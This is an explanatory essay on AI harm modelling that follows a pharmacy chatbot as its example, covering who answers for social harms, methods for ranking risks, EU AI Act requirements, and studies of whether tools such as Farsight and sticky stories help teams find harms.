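The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction based on an extreme case in which chatbots replace search engines completely. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much publishers cut back as visits to their sites fall. Without that measurement, they could misjudge the loss as badly as someone who counted only the uploads of AI music.

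### Call centres

A customer who asks a chatbot about a late parcel harms no one. If millions of customers do the same, companies may need fewer people to answer the phone, and call-centre workers who never used the chatbot could lose their jobs.

It is hard to tell how many jobs chatbots eliminate. If call centres shrank as chatbots spread, it would be reasonable to suspect that AI was a cause, but some of the jobs might have disappeared anyway, because companies also cut staff when sales are weak or when customers move to websites and apps. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't adopt chatbots.

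Figures from a single country could also mislead, because the number of jobs there can grow while the worldwide total falls, especially if companies in rich countries are still moving work abroad.

Counting jobs also misses part of the harm. A worker who goes straight from a call centre to a lower-paid shop job has lost income but may never appear in the unemployment figures.

The pharmacy can measure how its own chatbot affects jobs, though not how chatbots affect employment everywhere. If the chatbot replaces 5,000 six-minute phone calls a month, it saves 500 hours of work, or roughly three full-time jobs. The managers know whether they cut those jobs, retrained the staff or gave them more time with customers at the counter. Depending on that decision, three people could lose their income or have better work, even though the feature works equally well in either case.

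### How much should one team answer for?

Developers have good reasons to say they can't foresee social harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) acknowledge in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that risks are hard to identify before launch, because they depend on how a technology interacts with human behaviour and policy in different societies. The ECHO matrix omits social harms for a similar reason. A team may also foresee a harm but be unable to prevent it. If one company closes its music generator, for example, customers can use another.

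When people misuse a feature, companies can also blame the user. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompts Grok for illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Those users do deserve blame, but X can only catch and punish them one at a time, after they have made the picture. Changing the feature would stop all of them at once.

Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that developers could have prevented many harms if they had known what similar technologies had already done. Learning about past harms is easier than predicting the future, but before launch a team has many of them to consider and can't be sure which will recur. Grok's developers, however, had an obvious precedent. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

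Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts from 16,312 news articles about AI, published by outlets in 27 countries. The collection is incomplete because the articles were all in English and journalists don't cover every harm, but a team can use it to find out in an afternoon what harm similar products have caused.

Allaham and colleagues also report a concern that companies that assess their own products will focus on risks that are relatively easy to address and leave out the social ones. X's reports on child safety look like an example, since checking users' ages is easier than controlling what millions of adults do with photos.

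The disagreement is easier to settle by asking separately, in each case, whether the team could have foreseen the harm and whether it could have reduced the harm by acting alone.

| Harm | Could the team have foreseen it? | Could one company reduce it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised photos on X | Yes, from existing nudification sites | Yes; the number fell when X limited the feature |
| Royalties lost to AI music | The direction, but not the size | Hardly, for one music generator; much more, for a streaming service |
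| Websites that stop publishing | The direction, but not the size | Only if it handles a large share of people's questions |
| Call-centre jobs | The direction, but not where or how many | For its own staff |
| Unneeded doctors' appointments | Yes, by counting how often the assistant recommends one | Yes, for nearby patients |

A company is most clearly responsible for a harm that it can both foresee and reduce. If it can foresee a harm but do little to reduce it, it can still publish its figures so that someone with more power, such as a streaming service or a government, can act on them.

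European law has moved in this direction. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, which have the most control, to assess social risks, but it doesn't require this of a pharmacy. Under the new ban on nudification, makers of general image tools need safeguards if the forbidden images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the tools, according to *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026).

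It can still be unclear who is responsible for a feature when one company makes it and another offers it. xAI made Grok but was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Both regulators had jurisdiction over X, but X left Grok out of its risk reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. She wants the European Commission to rule that platforms can't choose which of their integrated services to assess.

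The harm can also go unnoticed inside a company, because each team sees only its own feature. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to divide up responsibility for systemic, or society-wide, risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A pharmacy chain doesn't need that much structure, but it could name an owner for each risk. The assistant's team could count how often the assistant tells people to see a doctor, and a senior pharmacist could ask local surgeries how many of those visits were necessary. If most were not, the team could replace "see your doctor" with advice on which symptoms need a doctor and how long to wait.

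## Which harms should be dealt with first?

By now the pharmacy's harm model could easily contain sixty entries, and its team can't work on all of them at once. Few of a product's harms are both serious and likely, so the usual advice to start with those leaves most of the list unranked. There are several rules for weighing severity against likelihood, and they can put the same list in opposite orders.

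Suppose the assistant handles 2 million conversations a month. The team is comparing three problems and has rated the severity of each from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (life-threatening).

| Problem | Likelihood per conversation | Cases a month | Severity label | Label × cases | Weight per case | Weight × cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
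| Warnings missing in Polish | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Parent gives a child the wrong dose | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Multiplying each severity label by the number of monthly cases ranks the wrong opening hours first and the child's double dose last. This treats a double dose as only five times as bad as a wasted trip, which nobody on the team believes. The last two columns instead use the team's estimates of how much worse each problem is than a wasted trip, which reverses the order.

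The weights are invented, but the team doesn't have to defend the exact figure of 100,000. With two cases a month, the wrong dose outranks the opening hours at any weight above 5,000, and the missing warnings at any weight above 25,000. So the team only has to decide whether one child's double dose is worse than 5,000 wasted trips, and whether it is worse than 25,000. The weight of 50 for a missing warning is an average, since most customers who don't see the warning come to no harm. If one omission in 1,000 leads to a serious bleed, and the team gives a bleed a weight of 50,000, the average is 50.

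### Labels and quantities

The standard way to rank risks is to multiply severity by likelihood. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to do this, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). If both numbers are actual quantities, their product is the average amount of harm to expect, which is sensible to reduce. But severity labels give only an order. Labels of 1, 3 and 5 put the three problems in the same order as 1, 50 and 100,000 would, and don't show how much worse one problem is than another. The FMEA score has the same flaw because it multiplies three labels.

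Many organisations also label the likelihood, and read the priority off a coloured grid called a *risk matrix*. Suppose the pharmacy uses five likelihood bands. Band 1 covers harms rarer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, band 2 starts at that rate, and each later band starts at ten times the rate of the one before. Wrong opening hours fall in band 4, missing warnings in band 3 and the wrong dose in band 1. Multiplying the two labels gives 4, 9 and 5, so the missing warnings now come first.

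The bands also hide large differences. A wrong dose that happened 13 times a month would be in the same band as one that happened once in five months. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression and finds that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two people can get opposite ratings from the same facts, because each has to decide what counts as "severe".

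Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A matrix with only two levels shows how. Give each hazard a frequency and a severity between 0 and 1, and call anything above 0.5 high. A hazard that is high on one count is a medium risk, and a hazard that is high on neither is a low risk. Now suppose the two numbers always add up to 0.75, so that hazards get milder as they get more frequent:

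- A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 has a product of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium.
- A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 has a product of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low.

The "low" risk is four times as large as the "medium" one. Every medium risk in this group has a product below 0.125, and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore gets all of these comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. Real hazards are not distributed this neatly, but the pharmacy's three problems follow the same pattern.

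*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the labels with real quantities, using ranges and probability distributions to show the uncertainty. The pharmacy could do this without knowing the exact rate of wrong doses. If it estimates the rate at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 conversations, then between 0.2 and 20 children a month get a wrong dose, and the weighted total is between 20,000 and 2 million. Every value in that range is higher than the total for the opening hours, and the total for wrong doses is also higher than the total for the missing warnings unless the rate is lower than 1 in 4 million.

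Testing alone won't narrow the range much, because pharmacists would have to check millions of conversations. The team will have to build its estimate from parts it can measure, such as how many product records are out of date and how often parents follow a suggested dose without reading the label.

The weights are harder to set, because many people refuse to say how many wasted trips equal one sick child. The question is uncomfortable, but a team that refuses to answer it still has to decide which problem to deal with first.

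### Microsoft's four factors

Microsoft's harms modelling guide lists four factors for teams to consider. Severity is how acutely the technology could affect someone's well-being, and scale is how widely the effect could spread across populations or groups. Probability is how likely an effect is, and frequency is how often a person or group would experience it.

A monthly total doesn't show how often each person is harmed. Ten thousand wrong answers could mean one each for 10,000 customers or a hundred each for 100 customers. Repetition matters because a man who checks his partner's prescriptions every night can control her life in a way he could not by looking once.

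The guide has no formula for combining the factors. If the pharmacy scored each factor out of five and added the scores, wrong opening hours might get 1 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 12 and the wrong dose 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The wrong dose would rank lower despite being more severe, because the other three factors all measure, in some way, how much of the harm there is.

The factors are more useful for finding easy comparisons, where one harm is at least as bad as another on every factor and worse on at least one. The worse harm should then come first, whatever formula is used to combine the factors. C2PA gave seven harms its top rating on all five factors, so those seven belong at the top of its list.

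Harms are hard to rank when the more severe one is less likely. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a training unit for developers, tells teams to start with the most likely and impactful harms. Its example is a cooking assistant that might make people ill by suggesting cooking times that are too short, or give someone a recipe for a lethal poison. The poison is worse, but the wrong cooking times are probably far more common. Microsoft leaves the ranking to the team, with policy or legal experts if necessary, and acknowledges that it can be subjective.

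### Putting severity first

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, and with those that would become impossible to put right if it waited. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can undo it. In Microsoft's guide, "scale" instead means how far the harm spreads, so a team that borrows from both should say which meaning it is using.

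Microsoft's four factors don't include whether a harm can be undone, and they should. The pharmacy can apologise for a wasted trip and send a voucher, but it can't undo the harm if a woman's controlling partner finds out she is taking contraceptives.

In February 2026, Microsoft also moved towards putting severity first in its advice on threat modelling for AI. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. Staff can deal with rare but severe failures case by case, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for products with huge numbers of users, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, yet its low likelihood makes it easy to dismiss.

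The warning is fair, but the mistake comes from dismissing a "one in a million" harm without checking how many million conversations there are, not really from multiplying. In the pharmacy's table, multiplying puts the wrong dose first, as long as the team counts cases per month and uses weights it believes.

Rare failures are also hard to handle case by case. The pharmacy has two wrong doses a month among 2 million conversations, so software has to find the suspicious answers before a pharmacist can review them. A rare harm may therefore need automatic controls as much as a common one does.

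Ranking harms by severity first is difficult because almost any feature could lead to a death if enough went wrong. Wrong opening hours, for example, could kill a customer who has run out of insulin. If the team rates each problem by its worst case, nearly every problem gets a 5 for severity, but rating by the typical case overlooks that customer. Listing the rare case as a separate entry helps, but the team then has to consider likelihood again to decide which unlikely cases to list.

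A strict version of the rule also means that no number of smaller harms can outweigh a bigger one. At 2 million conversations a month, an error that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about once in 40 years. If that error could be fatal, the team would have to deal with it before the needless advice to see a doctor, which took 667 hours of doctors' time every week in the earlier example. The UN's version is less extreme because the number of people counts towards severity. But a team still has to choose weights, because it must decide how many mild cases are as bad as one grave case.

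### What 272 experts agreed on

Experts might agree on an order even without a good rule. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how much damage they expected by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments take no new measures.

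| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages differ little between these risks, and they have the same fault as the pharmacy's labels. On the study's scale, "severe" (4) goes up to a million deaths, while "substantial" (3) covers 1 to 99 casualties. A risk certain to kill 1,000 people would score 4. A risk with a 70% chance of killing 50 people and a 30% chance of killing 2 million would score only 3.6, although it would kill about 600,000 people on average. The last column is a better guide because it doesn't average the labels.

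Those chances may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so a government that put severity first would still have to choose among 18 risks.

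The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They rated AI users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the groups most at risk are mostly not the ones most able to reduce it.

Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. In the study, a rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings passed this test, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". A team can probably identify the people most at risk without much argument, but is likely to disagree about those in the middle of its list.

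The experts typically expected substantial damage, but they disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe, which was their largest disagreement about severity. Better evidence could reduce it, though some risks have no past record to learn from. Disagreement about responsibility is partly about values, so more data won't settle it.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by only 26.8% of them. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity. This may be because all the experts could choose any risk, whereas only those with relevant expertise had rated its severity. The experts may also have cared about harms that the severity scale measured badly.

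A product team shouldn't copy the experts' order. Over-reliance probably ranks low because it is hard to imagine it killing a million people, but over-reliance is how the child in the fever syrup case gets hurt. The ratings by industry are more useful to a pharmacy. The experts considered health care highly vulnerable to over-reliance, loss of privacy and discrimination.

The study also does not establish which risks are easiest to reduce. The experts expected affordable measures to make every risk less severe, and they expected the chance of catastrophe to fall most for some of the risks where it was highest. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or the chance may have fallen more only because it started higher.

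### Ranking harms without severity scores

People can disagree about how severe even a single event is. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often give the same incident different severity ratings. Raters in a study of Farsight, a tool that helps developers think of harms, also showed low agreement. Vei and colleagues therefore tried to rank harms using only the order of severity levels, without deciding how much worse one level is than the next.

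Their data were 816 annotations of AI incidents, which experts made in March and April 2024 for AIAAIC, a public repository. Each annotation links a kind of harm to a group that suffered it. The researchers put nine groups in order of severity, with artists and content creators at the bottom, vulnerable groups in seventh place, and the general public at the top. A kind of harm gets a high score if it falls mostly on groups near the top. The paper defines the score as the area under a curve, but with nine groups this simplifies to:

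score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harm came first with a score of 0.85, which means an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial and business harm came last with 0.51.

Averaging the ranks still relies on an unstated assumption that every step from one group to the next is equal, just as the pharmacy's labels did. The method also ranks groups rather than injuries, so a worker's death counts for less than a nuisance to the general public. Because the score uses each group's share of the annotations, a kind of harm with ten cases can outrank one with a thousand.

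Vei and colleagues describe their order of groups as illustrative, and tested how much it mattered. The ranking of harms hardly changed when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, or when they removed a fifth of the annotations at random. But with the most extreme orders possible, the scores for political and physical harm could each be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86.

Political harm therefore ranks first largely because of the decision to put the government and the general public at the top. A pharmacy would have good reason to put children and people in crisis there instead, and it would get a different list. The method is best for showing which harms fall on the people a team has already decided it most wants to protect.

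### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law first sorts AI systems by use. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, the Act bans some practices and sets strict rules for a list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Most other systems face few rules. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from a German regulator, includes customer service chatbots in this group.

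The pharmacy assistant would probably belong there too, unless its dosing advice made it a medical device. A chatbot that could lead to a child getting a double dose may therefore face lighter rules than software that sorts CVs. Classifying products by intended use is simpler than estimating harm, but it can miss a dangerous feature in an ordinary product.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk in the AI Act as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but leaves open how to combine them. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. This doesn't require bad intent, so it would include a worried customer asking a medicines chatbot about chest pain.

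The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a company that provides a high-risk system to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse and whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

The article also sets an order for the remedies. The company should remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate. It must also give information, and training where appropriate, to the organisations that use the system, but it can't use a warning in place of a feasible design change.

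Under Article 9, the company must test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The remaining risk must be one the company can judge acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because twenty small risks may add up to a large one. But Article 9 doesn't define what is acceptable, so two companies could get the same test results for the same system and make different decisions.

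Article 27 is closer to a harm model. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use certain credit and insurance systems. Before they first use a high-risk system, the European Commission's *Article 27* requires most of them to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has six parts:

- how the organisation will use the system
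- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what harm could come to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation sends the results to the authorities and updates the assessment when something changes, but it doesn't have to rank the harms. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions health care as an area where private companies may provide public services, so a pharmacy chain might have to carry out an assessment if it used a high-risk system.

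Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

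The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, companies that want to prepare for Article 9 will have to choose their own way of ranking harms.

### From a ranking to a decision

A less important harm is sometimes the better one to work on first. Suppose it takes one day to correct the opening hours, ten days to add the Polish warnings and sixty days to rebuild the product records behind the wrong doses. Using the weights in the table, each day of work removes 10,000 units of monthly harm for the opening hours, 5,000 for the warnings and about 3,300 for the doses. If one engineer has to do all three jobs, starting with the opening hours leads to the least harm overall, because it delays the others by only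 a day. Cox similarly criticises risk matrices because an organisation can't tell from their categories where its money would reduce the most risk.

Under that plan, the doses would stay wrong for 71 days, and at two cases a month nearly five children would receive a wrong dose. The pharmacy needs to limit the harm straight away, before it fixes the cause.

Stopping the assistant from answering any question about children's doses might make things worse. If 20,000 parents a month ask such questions and, without an answer, one in 5,000 guesses and gives a double dose, there would be four cases a month instead of two. A narrower limit would block only questions about medicines whose records nobody has checked against the current label. If there are 200 of those questions a month, or about seven a day, pharmacists could answer them by phone.

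Some limits shouldn't depend on the ranking. Microsoft advises teams to decide early which actions a system must never take. The pharmacy might decide that the assistant must never give a dose when the record and the label disagree, even if they disagree only twice a year.

The team can just *monitor* some harms, provided that they are mild or the pharmacy can put them right. Needless advice to see a doctor is a good candidate. The team should choose a figure that will make it act, such as one unnecessary appointment for every hundred users. For injuries, a single case should be enough. The EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, would be a sensible trigger. Monitoring alone is not enough for harms that can't be undone, because the team would act only after someone had been hurt.

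The remaining option is *not to launch*. Suppose the pharmacy decided before testing to accept at most one wrong dose a year. Its new checks stop 95% of the 24 cases a year, which leaves 1.2, so the assistant narrowly fails. But if the earlier guess is right, parents who got no answer would give 48 wrong doses a year, so withholding the feature would hurt far more children than launching it. The team should have set its threshold by comparing the assistant with what parents would do without it. If it changes the threshold only after seeing the result, it will need to justify the change on grounds other than the failed test.

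The case against the family account's shared prescription list is stronger, because the list saves relatives a little time but puts some women in danger. A warning won't stop a controlling partner, and monitoring won't identify him, because his visits look like any other relative's. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature rather than accept the risk when they can't defend it without unacceptable harm to stakeholders. The pharmacy could launch the app with private lists instead. A controlling partner could still demand to see the woman's phone, so the team should mark the harm as reduced and keep it in the harm model.

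## Does harm modelling find harms that teams would otherwise miss?

Even a perfect ranking covers only the harms that someone has written down. Suppose the pharmacy's team spends a day on harm modelling and adds ten entries to its list. This improves the list only if some of the new entries are likely or serious enough to deserve attention, and customers are no safer until the pharmacy changes something that would have hurt them. Researchers have tested whether various aids produce longer lists, but there is much less evidence that the lists are better, and almost none that using the aids has prevented injuries.

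### A test of Microsoft's guide

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test in *Farsight*. They compared two versions of a tool they had built with an online document that combined Microsoft's harms modelling guide and Shelby and colleagues' list of harm types. The full version, Farsight, runs beside the window in which someone writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about incidents with similar products, and uses a language model to suggest uses, stakeholders and harms, which the user can edit and add to in a branching diagram. Farsight Lite leaves out the diagram.

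The participants were 42 people at Google who build prototypes with language models. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause, without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to list harms from software that detects toxic text, using one of the three aids. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Comparing the two unaided lists shows whether people had learned anything they could use on their own.

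| Aid in the middle task (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Microsoft's guide with Shelby and colleagues' list | −0.14 |

Practice alone doesn't explain the gains, because the people with the guide had just as much of it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some of them out, since three listed fewer harms afterwards. In a separate comparison, 28 people used both the guide and one of the tools, and ended up with about four more harms with the tool than with the guide. That result is less impressive, because the tool wrote many of the harms and people only had to choose which to keep.

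Several people who used the guide said they had begun to think more about under-represented groups. With all three aids, more participants started from how people would use the feature rather than from how it might fail, a change that counting harms doesn't capture.

The conditions also didn't suit the guide, because Microsoft prefers people with different jobs to do the exercise together, and here one person had 25 minutes to do it alone. Still, the result suggests that emailing the guide to a developer may not be enough to get a useful harm model. An earlier classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), concluded that impact assessment templates could help people imagine harms, but it relied on surveys that participants answered immediately before and after filling in a template. Wang and colleagues also ran their last unaided task straight after the aided one, so their study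 can't show whether the gains lasted.

### Were the extra harms worth listing?

To judge quality, Wang and colleagues recruited seven raters with experience in responsible AI, including four of the study's authors. Three raters scored each of the 989 harms for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. None of the aids significantly changed the average scores of the harms that people listed unaided. This could mean the extra harms were as good as the others, but the raters disagreed too much to establish that.

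The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two people sort harms into likely and unlikely, and each calls half of them likely. They would agree on 50% of the harms by chance. If they actually agree on 57%, kappa is (0.57 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.14.

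That was the value for likelihood in the Farsight study, and the value for severity was only 0.09. The researchers used a version of kappa that counts close scores as partial agreement. One participant had written that a wrong summary might harm a journalist's reputation. This harm received likelihood scores of 1, 4 and 3, and severity scores of 1, 3 and 4.

Ratings this noisy can easily hide a real difference in quality, so a tool could have added mostly trivial harms without a detectable change in the average ratings. The experts in the Delphi study also disagreed, about much larger risks, so training raters better may not be enough.

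These raters were scoring imaginary products. A product team can settle some disagreements by testing the real product or asking a pharmacist, but it will still have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other.

### Filling in the form without thinking

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to think about harm, many people at work would rather not. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to practise responsible AI (RAI). The organisation had templates, training and a supportive governance team, but its data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".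 One team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that these people had learned from news stories to associate responsible AI with race and gender. When a project seemed to involve neither, these people assumed there was nothing to discuss and overlooked privacy and safety.

This was one organisation, but public documents suggest the habit is common. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model card describes a model and is supposed to cover its risks. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risk. Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and about 85% had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered.

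Copying a section is sometimes reasonable, because a developer who makes a small change to someone else's model inherits most of its risks. But a copied section leaves out harms that arise only from the new use, which are the harms a product team most needs to find.

If the form were mandatory, more teams would complete it, but they wouldn't necessarily think more carefully about harms. The Microsoft template in Nahar and colleagues' study lets a team write "N/A" when a fairness goal doesn't apply. The pharmacy could ask for one sentence explaining why the goal doesn't apply, and have someone from outside the team read it. A person who has to explain why nobody will get worse service from the assistant may remember the customers who use it in Polish.

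### Stories that hold people's attention

Nahar and colleagues tried to make people care by showing them stories that a language model had invented about their own projects. They designed these *sticky stories* to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs according to how often people use each lift. Only one employee, who is disabled, uses the accessible lift, so the system keeps postponing its maintenance, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside.

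In the experiment, 29 practitioners filled in two sections of Microsoft's template for their own projects. Everyone did the first section without stories. For the second, some read sticky stories and others read ordinary ones. A language model wrote both kinds. The table shows averages per person.

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
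| Minutes on the second section | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Kinds of harm in the first section | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New kinds of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The paper's introduction misleadingly describes the difference in time as tenfold. People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as people with ordinary stories, and about three times as long as they had spent on their own first section. Only the increase from the first section to the second was more than ten times as large, at 11.2 minutes against 0.8. Reading time can't account for most of the difference, since the two sets of stories were about the same length.

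The number of new kinds of harm was more than four times as high with sticky stories, but that group had found fewer kinds in the first section and so had more left to discover. Over both sections, that group found an average of 2.19 kinds per person, about 40% more than the others' 1.54.

Participants wrote their second list with the stories in front of them, so some of the harms may have come from the language model rather than from them. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the tool away before the final task. On the other hand, Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited people with little interest in responsible AI, who rarely volunteer for such studies. The five participants who were already keen on responsible AI gained little from the stories.

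The system picks the most severe invented stories without estimating how likely they are, so a team could spend its time on an accident that will never happen. The fever syrup case might not be surprising enough to be chosen, because out-of-date records are a familiar problem. Stories are a good way to start a discussion, but the team should check its own records before deciding what to fix.

Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything. Nine replied, and the six of them who had read sticky stories described steps such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. These replies are the closest any of the experiments came to showing that harm was prevented, but they came from a self-selected minority, and nobody checked whether the changes had protected anyone.

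### AI help for a whole team

Language models have helped with this work since at least 2023, when Buçinca and colleagues introduced AHA!, a tool that uses either a language model or paid online workers to write short examples of how an AI system's failures could hurt each stakeholder. According to Wang and colleagues, Buçinca's team evaluated AHA! by interviewing responsible AI researchers. Interviews can show that experts find such examples useful, but not that a product team would find more harms with them.

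*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI help. In ten workshops, 54 people listed benefits, risks and remedies for either a companion chatbot or a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI assistant that offered hints on request, grouped similar ideas and looked up real incidents. Five judges then rated each entry.

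| Risks only | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more entries, but only 16 of the 79 extra entries were risks, and the rest were benefits and remedies. The judges also found the chatbot risks more plausible and more severe when teams had AI help. For the kidney system, they found the risks no more plausible or severe with AI, but more specific to the product.

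The comparison is weaker than it looks from the number of participants. Each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI help had only one team, so one unusually good team could account for much of the difference between combinations.

People who had AI help with the chatbot also felt less anxious about it and were more willing to recommend it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit. It could also be a danger, because a team that has written a long list of risks may feel it has dealt with them without changing the product.

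Most participants preferred to come up with their own ideas first and ask the assistant for help when they got stuck or ran short of time. One said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", which is the kind of over-reliance the exercise was meant to look for.

### Who is in the room

The results for the kidney system suggest that AI can't easily replace knowledge that the team lacks. Govers and colleagues recruited students, researchers and company employees rather than transplant specialists, and think the assistant's suggestions help most when people know enough to build on them. The judges worked in law or AI engineering, so they may not have recognised a good specialist point.

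People's jobs also affect whether they think about harm. Before building Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people who wrote instructions for language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered potential harms while writing, but none of the six without it did. Nationality can matter too. One participant in the later experiment had thought about the product from an American point of view and had not imagined a government using it to monitor people's phones.

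Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) argue in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* that experts with similar backgrounds may overlook effects on people unlike themselves. They trained a small language model on harms described in news from 30 countries, and it covered some categories of harm that GPT-4 tended to leave out. *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, an opinion piece from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, recommends asking people who know the work to write scenarios, such as journalists for a journalism tool.

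Including people the product could hurt is sensible, but the experiments on Farsight, sticky stories and brainstorming didn't test it, because none compared teams with and without such people. In ECHO, too, students rather than patients judged what might happen to patients. For the pharmacy, the case for inviting other people rests on specific things they would know. Counter staff have met customers who demand to know what their wives have ordered, and a Polish-speaking customer can say which English labels are hard to follow.

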